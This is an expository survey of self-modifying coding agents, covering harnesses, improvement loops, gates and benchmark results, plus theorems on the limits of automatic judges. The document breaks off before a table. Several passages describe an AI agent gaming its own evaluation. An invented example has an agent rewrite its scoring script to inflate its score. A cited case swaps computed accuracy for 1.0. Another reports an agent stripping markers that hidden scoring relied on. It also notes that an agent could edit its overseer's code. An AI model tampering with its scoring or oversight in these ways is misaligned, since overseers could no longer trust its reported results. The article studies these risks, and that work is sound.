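# Coding agents that edit their own tests, harnesses and planners

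## What a self-modifying coding agent is and which parts it can change

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and checks the results, often for hours without human help. A self-modifying coding agent does the same work on its own source code. It can do this because the software around the model is ordinary code, which the agent can edit as it would any other repository. Researchers have built systems that do this over many rounds, testing each new version and keeping some of them.

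That surrounding software is usually called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model: the code that builds the text the model receives, runs the tools it requests, controls its loop and checks its work. The term "harness engineering" has been in circulation only since February 2026, and many papers still use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing as "harness". The model inside the harness is called the base model. A harness can be very small. One of the eleven agents, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, a command shell, yet its developers report scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and different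 dates.

### The inner loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes how the parts of the company's Codex agent work together. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

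The inner loop is the cycle of reading, editing and running code within a task. One request can take hundreds of tool calls, and each call makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length.

On its own, the model cannot open a file or carry anything over from one call to the next, which is why the harness affects results so much. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a benchmark of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. These counts are too small to trust the ratio. The paper also cites a larger comparison, on 169 repair tasks, in which a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the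 model held fixed.

### Four parts an agent can edit

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the editable harness into four parts. Its experiments started from a 142-line harness with one Python file for each part.

The context and memory code determines how much of the history stays in the prompt, what the harness shortens or drops, and which notes are kept from one session to the next. In one experiment, an edit to this code made it keep only the beginning and end of tool outputs more than two turns old.

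The planner, or control code, determines what the agent does next, how many turns it gets, when it delegates work to a second agent and when it stops. It can be as simple as a turn limit and a rule for breaking out of repeated commands, or it can be an agent itself. In one harness for long coding sessions, for example, Anthropic used separate agents for planning, code generation and evaluation. The to-do list that a model writes during a task is not part of the planner, because the inner loop produces it and it lasts only for that task.

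Tools are the actions the model can take, together with the code that carries them out and trims their output. The agent might, for example, replace a command that prints a whole file with one that shows fifty lines at a time.

The last part is code that runs checks when the model signals that it has finished. It can run the test suite or confirm that the agent changed at least one file, and send the agent back to work if the check fails. It matters whether the check is code or an instruction in the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia tried a written rule in the prompt forbidding the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a project not used in the search, the number of runs that stopped without verification rose from three to six. With a coded check it was zero, though that harness had also gained other improvements. These are small numbers, but the mechanism is clear,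 because code can keep a run open even when the model ignores a rule in its prompt.

This list deliberately omits permissions, the rules on what an agent may access. Both Barbaste et al. and Gertler et al. count permissions as part of the harness. Shah and Kathrotia want permissions, grading code and logs kept where the agent cannot rewrite them. Existing systems do not always do this.

### The outer loop

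The outer loop changes the harness between tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as changing a reusable part of the agent's own configuration, keeping the change and using it later. An agent that fixes a failing patch is doing ordinary work, because it has changed the task's code.

A round has four steps. The first is diagnosis, in which the system runs the current version on a set of tasks and looks for recurring failures. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label each failed run with the reason it was rejected, the behaviour behind that reason, and how much that behaviour contributed to the failure. They group two runs only if all three labels match, because two runs that both timed out may need different repairs.

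Next, a model proposes an edit. In Self-Harness, this is the same model that does the tasks. It uses the grouped failures to write several distinct candidates, each a small change aimed at one failure pattern. A typical edit, written by the model MiniMax M2.5, was a rule that tells the agent after 50 tool calls to stop repeating itself, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. The term "self-modifying" also covers systems in which a different model writes the edits.

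The system then validates the candidate version by running it on tasks and scoring it, and either keeps or discards it. The simplest systems keep only one current version. Others keep an archive of versions from which later ones can start, so a mediocre version may still become a parent. A version's chain of ancestors is its lineage. The best-known system with an archive is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

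A little notation makes this exact. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair of model weights and surrounding software. With h for the harness, the agent in round t is

Aₜ = (θ, hₜ)

where θ, the weights, carries no round number because it stays the same throughout. If h′ is the proposed harness, then

hₜ₊₁ = h′ if the gate accepts the proposal, and hₜ₊₁ = hₜ if it does not.

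Everything the agent gains or loses from round to round therefore lies in h, apart from chance variation between runs.

### Three things called tests

During a task, the agent writes tests to check whether its patch works. It may freely rewrite or delete these tests, and a poor one can at worst cause the agent to fail the task.

A benchmark's official tests run after the agent has stopped. Together with the scripts that count the results, or sometimes a model that judges them, they form the evaluator, which turns the agent's work into a score. (Confusingly, programmers also call the software that runs a benchmark a "harness". As Barbaste and colleagues point out, that kind wraps an agent in order to test it, while an agent's harness wraps a model in order to make it act.)

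The gate is a rule that accepts or rejects a proposed version, usually by comparing the evaluator's score for the new harness with its score for the old one. In Self-Harness, the number of passes must not fall on either of two task sets and must rise on at least one. The gate therefore rejects a version that passes ten more tasks on one set but one fewer on the other, even though its total is higher. Shah and Kathrotia's gate also limits the amount of text processed per task. It rejected an edit that raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18, because the edit improved results on the tasks used to develop it but worsened them on the validation tasks and exceeded the text limit.

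Many of the scores in this field come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent a real issue report from an open-source Python project and scores the agent's patch with that project's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people have screened for solvable tasks, and SWE-bench Lite is another, smaller subset. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as building a program or processing a dataset, each in an isolated environment.

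Held-out tasks are never used in the improvement loop and are reserved for checking whether a gain is general. Papers differ in how strictly they apply the term. Zhang and colleagues call one of the two task sets in Self-Harness "held-out" because the model proposing edits never sees it, but their gate uses that set in every round, so the surviving versions are partly ones that happened to do well on it. Shah and Kathrotia used separate sets of tasks, with 12 for finding edits, 8 for the gate, and 40 only for scoring the finished harnesses. Those 40 tasks give cleaner evidence of a general gain, though such a small set leaves a wide margin of error.

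### An invented example

Suppose an agent works on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Its first version passes 40, fails 40 and runs out of time on 20. Diagnosis shows that it often stops without running the code it changed, so it adds a check to its harness that prevents it from stopping until the project's tests have run after the last edit. The new version passes 46, fails 34 and again runs out of time on 20. The gate compares 46% with 40% and accepts the new version. The measured score, which the evaluator reports, has risen, and so has the true score, meaning how well the agent does what its designers want.

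In the next round, diagnosis points to the timeouts. The scoring script is in the same repository as the harness, and the agent edits it to leave out any task without a result, adding a comment that slow machines should not distort the average. The agent solves the same 46 tasks as before, but the script now divides by 80 instead of 100. It reports 57.5%, and the gate accepts this version too.

The scoring error can also make the gate reject good edits and keep bad ones. A third edit might let the agent finish ten of the tasks it used to time out on and pass three of them. The agent would then solve 49 tasks, the most so far, but the script would report 49 out of 90, or 54.4%. That is lower than 57.5%, so the gate would reject the edit. An edit that made the agent stall on ten tasks it would otherwise have failed would score 46 out of 70, or 65.7%, and the gate would keep it. Held-out tasks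 would not reveal the error if the same script scored them.

Both accepted edits looked like maintenance, and the second need not have involved any wish to cheat, but they changed different things. Gertler and colleagues distinguish new tools, which alter what an agent can do, from changes to tests, which alter how its work is judged. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) uses the name "harness tampering" for edits that break the integrity of how versions are run, scored, chosen, recorded or passed on, whatever the motive. In the paper's opening example, which is cruder than the one here, two lines hidden among mostly harmless changes replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The official tests and the gate's rule are intact, but if the gate relies on the saved number, it still judges the version by a false score.

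The example also shows negative and positive feedback, ideas that Ren and colleagues trace to the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby in the 1940s and 1950s. Negative feedback reduces a departure from a target, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room. Positive feedback enlarges the departure, whether or not the result is good. A gate with a sound score provides negative feedback because it discards versions that solve fewer tasks. The edit to the script creates positive feedback because unfinished tasks now raise the score, so a version that leaves more tasks unfinished is more likely to become the parent of the next version. Drift is an agent's movement away from its intended behaviour over a series of accepted changes like these.

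### Three views of what self-editing can achieve

One view is that testing each change makes self-editing workable. By contrast, the Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software built on language models, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results instead. On this view, the invented example above is a badly designed experiment, and the remedy is to move the scoring script where the agent can't access it.

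A second view is that no automatic judge can guarantee improvement, wherever the script is stored. A gate can at most ensure that the measured score does not fall. Zhou and colleagues note that a passing test checks only selected behaviour, and that success on a task is weak evidence that the agent itself has improved. Someone can accept this and still think testing is good enough for most purposes. The disagreement with the first view is therefore largely about how much measured and true scores differ in practice, and whether the gap widens over many rounds.

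The third view is that the base model sets the limit. A harness edit can stop a capable model from quitting early or losing track of its files, but it may do little for a model that cannot work out the repair. Shah and Kathrotia build this into their diagnosis step. Their method proposes no edit when the tools work and the relevant information is in the prompt, but every attempt still fails on the substance of the problem. If such failures soon make up most of what remains, self-editing will run out of useful changes, and people will have less reason to hope for or fear much from it.

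Evidence on five questions could decide between these views. How often do agents interfere with the tests and records used to judge them? What happens when agents edit the planner, which steers their ordinary work and, in some systems, their work on themselves? Do small errors in accepted versions disappear or build up over successive versions? How much do locked tests prevent, meaning tests and scoring code that the agent cannot change or, in the stricter form, even read? When the gains level off, is the cause the harness or the model?

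## First view: test every change and keep what works

An agent built on a language model can't supply the proofs that Jürgen Schmidhuber required of his Gödel machine, because the effect of an edit depends on how the model responds to it. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, give the example of a tool that runs tests, which seems clearly useful but may confuse an agent if it was designed for a different setup. The practical way to find out whether the tool helps is to add it, run the agent on tasks with checkable answers and count the successes. They compare this to evolution, in which mutations come first and selection tests them afterwards.

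Coding agents suit this approach unusually well because editing an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at repairing other people's software should also get better at repairing its own. One benchmark can then measure both abilities, and each gain may make the next one easier. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It is plausible, and one of their experiments partly tests it.

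### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The researchers kept the starting agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. It had a command shell and an editing tool that could only display or overwrite whole files. Its base model in the SWE-bench experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. The archive contained only this agent at first.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent. Let α be the share of tasks an agent has solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

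w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children has almost the same weight, 0.047. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

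The next step is diagnosis. The main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but in the experiments a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read them. For each failed task, o1 received the agent's source code, the log of the attempt, the issue report, the agent's patch, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It listed possible improvements, chose one and wrote it up as an issue for a software engineer. It was told to propose a general improvement, not a fix for one particular repository. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time, and they see no fundamental obstacle to the agent diagnosing itself. Shah and Kathrotia class the system as one in which a model edits its own harness, which is true of the code-writing but not of the diagnosis.

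o1 saw the private tests, so the answers could have ended up in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and saw no sign of solutions written for particular tests.

The parent then receives o1's issue and changes its own codebase to address it. The resulting child is evaluated in stages. It first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. The staging saves money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 to run.

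A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench experiment met this standard, so nearly half of the self-edits broke the agent. Testing caught these failures, so the system could discard the broken children and keep their parents.

### What 80 rounds gained

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects, mostly the web framework Django, so the score covers a narrow range of software.

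Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Java. The starting agent scored 14.0% on the small set of tasks used in the search and 14.2% on the full benchmark, while the winning agent scored 38.0% and 30.7%. Selection probably explains part of the winning agent's lower score on the full benchmark, because an agent chosen for its score on a few tasks is likely to have been somewhat lucky on them.

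Most of the edits behind these gains are sound engineering. The agent became able to view a range of lines and to replace a single string instead of rewriting the whole file. Another edit made the harness check each patch and try again, up to three times, if the patch was empty or changed only test files. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

The best agent's ancestry includes two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have thrown both away. To measure how much the archive contributed, the researchers removed it and always edited the latest working version. This setup reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot. In another variant, they kept the archive but always chose the best agent as parent, which scored 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot.

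The most informative comparison for self-modification kept the archive but had the original agent write every edit. This variant reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the fixed editor achieved 19 of the 30 points gained, and letting improved agents write the edits added the other 11. This supports the idea that improvements help agents make further improvements, but it also shows that much of the gain doesn't require improved agents to write the edits.

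The evidence for those 11 points is thin. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no standard deviation for SWE-bench or for the variants. The full method also cost about twice as much as the variant with a fixed editor. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits while o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks, so the score did not directly measure the agent doing the editing.

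### What the agents could edit

The agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their limited computing budget and suggest letting agents change both in future work. HyperAgents, a later system, can also edit the procedure that produces its edits.

It is less clear whether the agents could edit the code that scored them. The paper's ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", which seems to include that code. The main text lists only the agent's own codebase, which the prompt for o1 describes as a main file, prompts, tools and utilities, without mentioning scoring code. Edits printed in the appendices change the main file, the tools and the agent's own unit tests.

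The code that Zhang and colleagues released leaves it unclear whether the agent could edit its own evaluator. The folders for running SWE-bench and Polyglot are in the same repository as the agent's main file and tools, next to the program that runs the outer loop. The agent may still have been unable to change its evaluation during a run, since the system may have given it a partial copy of the repository or used a separate copy for scoring. The ethics statement is probably loosely worded, and the evaluator was probably not a target for edits. But the wording matters because the argument for testing depends on the agent being unable to change the test.

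### How strict the gate should be

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps nearly everything that works and relies on parent selection to favour the better versions. Others have put more weight on choosing a single best agent. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did away with the separate "meta-agent" that earlier systems used to improve a task-solving agent. In their system the best version so far looks through the archive, picks an improvement and implements it. They define the best version by a formula that counts money and time as well as success:

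U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and a run that times out loses half its value. The base model was again Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, with o3-mini as a helper for hard reasoning. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

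Progress was uneven. The score was 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8 and 47% in round 9. It fell to 27% again in round 13, then peaked at 53% and finished at 51%. A bad round cost money but did little lasting harm, because the next edit could start from an earlier version. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the exact peak means little. The overall rise is still too large to be explained by chance.

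Part of that rise came from the test conditions. Robeyns and colleagues note that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from features that made file editing faster and cheaper. An agent with more time might have started with a higher score and improved less.

Their formula is reasonable, but it can reward behavior its designers don't want. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and uses half the permitted money and time. Its utility is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5. An agent that gives up on every task immediately, spending nothing, also gets 0.5. In the actual run, the agent came to solve more tasks, but the formula alone would not have prevented it from giving up.

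Self-Harness has a stricter gate, which rejects any edit that costs passes on either of its two task sets. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, also restrict edits to declared settings in one file. Each proposal comes with a record of the failure it targets, the expected effect and what it might make worse. They tested the method with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, which has agents carry out workflows across several applications. Scores rose on both task sets in all nine combinations. These are the pass rates, before and after, on the set that the proposing model never saw:

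| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Some of the gains are much stronger evidence than others. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one more success in 66 attempts, while its gain on AppWorld was measured on 90 tasks and is far too large to be luck. Because the gate also used these tasks, all nine figures probably make the final harnesses look slightly better than they are.

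The acceptance rule also judges each edit only separately. When several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them and makes the result the current harness, but doesn't test it until the start of the next round. Two edits that each help on their own could interfere with each other.

A strict rule can also block useful intermediate versions. Under the Self-Harness rule, the two weaker ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent could not have become parents. Builders also disagree about the limits on what may change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) argues that systems like Self-Harness leave no room for mechanisms outside the categories their designers chose, and that a capable model should develop its harness from its own experience. The paper also notes that the model proposing edits runs on the harness it is editing, so every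 accepted edit changes how it proposes the next one. No direct comparison between a strict gate and an open archive, with the same model and budget, settles which works better.

### Learning more from each failure

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor HGM base each edit on one failed run. One run is weak evidence, since the agent may have failed because of a flaw in its harness or something peculiar to the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., August 2026) proposed using the archive's records for comparisons as well.

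Their system has three ways to produce an edit. It can work from a single failure, as before. It can compare the same agent's runs on two tasks and look for a recurring weakness. Or it can compare agents from two lineages on the same task. If only one succeeded, the failing agent studies the successful run and adapts the useful behaviour to its own codebase, without copying the other agent's code. The comparisons use existing runs. To make more comparisons possible, the system gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has failed when it chooses what to test next.

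A small example shows why this should help. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on four parts of the harness, A, B, C and D, one of which is faulty. The fault could be in any of the four. The agent then fails another task, which depends on C, D, E and F. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in C or D. An editor choosing at random between those two parts has a one-in-two chance of finding the fault, up from one in four after the first failure.

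Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified agent whose parts are each either right or wrong. In their simulations, the advantage over HGM disappears when comparisons give no better chance of fixing a fault, as the explanation predicts. The model leaves out much of what makes real harnesses difficult, including that parts interact and that two failures may have different causes.

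The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, with a budget of 200 task runs and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while HGM reached 73.3% with the same budget, a difference of three tasks. The difference was much larger on a 60-task Polyglot set, where the Mendel Gödel Machine went from 50.8% to 93.2% and HGM reached 77.9%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score was 74.6% without comparisons between lineages and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. Unlike o1 in the earlier system, the agents had no access to private tests while they evolved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, so it is uncertain how much the results would vary.

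The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent did their main SWE-bench work with a 2024 model, and their best scores of 50% and 53% are now out of date. Before making any edits, the Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent already scored higher than both, although the task samples differ. The method still produces gains with newer models, as Self-Harness and the Mendel Gödel Machine found with models from 2026.

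### Whether the gains carry over

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a coding agent on SWE-bench, and the agent's advantage carried over to other models and another benchmark. This suggests that testing did not merely select an agent that suited SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the evolved harness, it scored 59.5% on 200 tasks, up from 19.0% in the original harness. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

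Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent that was evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against a starting score of 20.0%. Giving the Polyglot harness to other models barely improved their Polyglot scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain is about three extra tasks out of 225, which is very weak evidence that the improvements generalise across models, though Zhang and colleagues cite the figures to support that claim.

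The Mendel Gödel Machine has a better record. Liu and colleagues took the harness it had evolved on Polyglot and ran it unchanged on two sets of repository tasks. The score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and larger codebases, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. HGM's harness scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, worse than the starting harness, and did only slightly better than the starting harness on SWE-bench Multilingual. In a test with a different model, the harness evolved on SWE-bench raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%.

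Some self-edits are therefore useful well beyond the tasks used to select them, but the score inside the loop does not distinguish them from edits that aren't. An agent can still overfit, adapting to the peculiarities of its test tasks, even when nobody has changed the scoring code.

### Safeguards and stated worries

All of these researchers restricted their agents. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits. They monitored performance and code changes, and the archive kept the lineage of every version so that people could trace an edit or return to an earlier agent. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but their released code comes with a warning that it runs untrusted, model-written programs, which could act destructively through incompetence or misalignment. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers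 with no network access and read-only access to the host computer's files.

Robeyns and colleagues added a second model as an overseer. By default it examines the agent's activity every 30 seconds, looking for loops, wasted work or departures from the task. It can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel the run. A web interface lets people follow the same activity. Robeyns and colleagues also suggested adding safety tests to the benchmark set, which a version would have to pass before it could edit its successor, but the benchmarks in their experiments measured ability.

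These measures protect different things. A sandbox protects the computer outside it, but not the accuracy of a score computed from files the agent can change. A lineage helps people trace a bad edit once someone has noticed a problem. The overseer could catch trouble during a run, but the agent was free to edit the overseer's code. Two of the four benchmarks in that experiment were also defined in the agent's codebase. Hiding the scoring functions is not always enough either. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent removed the tool-use markers that those functions relied on.

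The builders do not treat a rising score as proof of a better agent. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains necessary but insufficient. They worry that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-editing could amplify misalignment over generations, while the code grows too complex for people to follow. Liu and colleagues warn that a mistaken or hostile edit can persist in an agent's descendants. Robeyns and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which a poor early idea, such as caching open files, led to more of the same kind. They also think monitoring the agent would clearly not be enough if it could retrain its own model.

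The Self-Harness group accepts that its gate would be too weak for higher-stakes changes, because a change can leave the pass rate intact and still cause harm that the tasks don't measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine also include a component that the agent cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

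## Second view: no automatic judge can guarantee improvement

Even a component that the agent cannot edit has to judge which versions are better, and people who distrust self-editing see this judgment as the weak point. Their best arguments are mathematical and concern what one program can determine about another, so they apply no matter how well engineers protect the gate and its tests.

### Proof instead of testing

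The Gödel machine avoids the problem by relying on proofs instead of tests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose initial software has two parts. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

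The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

utility of switching to it now > utility of keeping the current program.

A checking routine confirms that the proof ends in a statement of this form and then hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A machine that has proved the inequality therefore doesn't give up a larger gain by switching now. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

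The difficulty is finding the proofs. The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs, and gives each program w a probability P(w) = K^(−l), where K is the number of possible instructions and l is the program's length. In phase i it runs every program with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps. Short programs get most of the time, and the total allowance doubles with each phase. If w needs f steps to produce the proof, the search takes on the order of

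f / P(w)

steps. Suppose there are 10 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long. Then 1/P(w) is 10²⁰, and a proof that takes 1,000 steps to write could take about 10²³ steps to find. At a billion steps per second, that is about three million years. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the proof for that replacement with the slow one.

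Even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some real improvements because it could not prove them. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either.

### Sound gates and complete gates

Builders who give up on proof need a gate that always returns an answer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what such a gate could guarantee. They treat each agent as a program p with a true score J(p), which may be impossible to compute. The gate V takes the current agent p and a candidate q, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

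A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that isn't better:

V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), for all p and q.

It is complete if it never rejects a candidate that is better:

J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1, for all p and q.

Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both. The proof uses a very simple score, with J(p) = 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. Suppose a sound and complete gate V exists, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now take a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

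1. It computes V(p, q).
2. If the result is 1, it outputs 0.
3. If the result is 0, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, shows that q exists even though its definition looks circular, since q has to run the gate on itself. For any program number e, one can mechanically write a program f(e) that computes V(p, e) and outputs the opposite. The theorem guarantees a number q for which programs q and f(q) behave identically, so q does what the three steps describe. It always halts because V does.

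If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p's score, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p's score, so V is not complete. Either way V lacks a required property, so no such gate can exist.

The equivalent for a coding agent would be a new harness that contains a copy of the gate. The harness runs this copy on its own source code, then works badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it. The proof uses a simple score for convenience, but it works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

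Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their Theorem 2 goes further because it concerns a searcher, which only has to find one improvement when the proposals include one, without having to judge every candidate. The searcher may even read the code of the program that generates the proposals.

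No searcher can guarantee an improvement either. Suppose the generator first proposes a program q, then proposes the current agent p over and over. The program q runs the searcher on the generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, so the searcher has to return something, but the only other proposal is p, which is no improvement on itself.

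### Random and hidden gates

Making the gate random does not avoid Theorem 1, even though the bad candidate works by predicting the gate. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. A deterministic program could run that gate on every possible sequence of coin flips, work out the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

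Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a specific attacker. Secrecy also weakens with use, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its decisions or from a reviewer's comments. Self-editing systems often supply such feedback on purpose. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 read the benchmark's private tests before proposing each edit. The construction fails if proposals come from a source that cannot learn about the gate, but such a system would lack much of the feedback that makes its proposals useful.

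Some programs are hard to judge even though they make no reference to the gate. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number greater than 2 and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and watching it run for a million steps will not settle that. He also proves that watching a program can confirm that it has broken a prohibition, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. Similarly, a failed software test reveals a fault, but a thousand passes do not rule one out.

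### What a time limit restores

Both guarantees return if the score has a time limit. In Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues replace J with a score J_T that counts only what a program does in its first T steps. They also allow at most B proposals and at most T_E steps to generate each one. The searcher then scores the current agent, generates the proposals one at a time, runs each for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher. Leaving aside the overhead of simulation, this takes at most

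(B + 1) × T + B × T_E

steps. The searcher never returns a candidate that fails to raise J_T. If generation finishes in time and any of the B proposals would raise J_T, it returns one that does.

The earlier trick fails here because q would have to run the whole searcher inside itself. The searcher needs more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0. This protection takes a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must spend nearly the whole limit on some of them, so no general method is always much faster than running the candidate.

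The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems already work under limits of this kind, with timeouts and a fixed number of rounds, so Theorems 1 and 2 do not show that these loops must fail. But Theorem 3's guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted updates in which that score rises every round while the true score falls.

Theorem 3 also assumes that one run determines a program's score, but a coding agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Moser and colleagues extend the theorem to random environments, but their gate has to sum the exact probabilities of all possible histories, which is infeasible for a language model working in a real codebase. In practice, gates estimate scores from samples, so they make statistical errors even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

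### The price of fewer mistakes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured these errors. They ran a self-editing harness for 30 rounds with two 2026 models on two reading-comprehension benchmarks and one set of programming problems, and repeated each combination five times. The simplest gate, which they call greedy, accepts any edit that raises the validation score. Their own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted edits that do unacceptable harm. PACE, an earlier gate, limits the chance of error in each round separately. The two SGM gates limit the chance of making even one mistake in the whole run. These are the averages over the six combinations:

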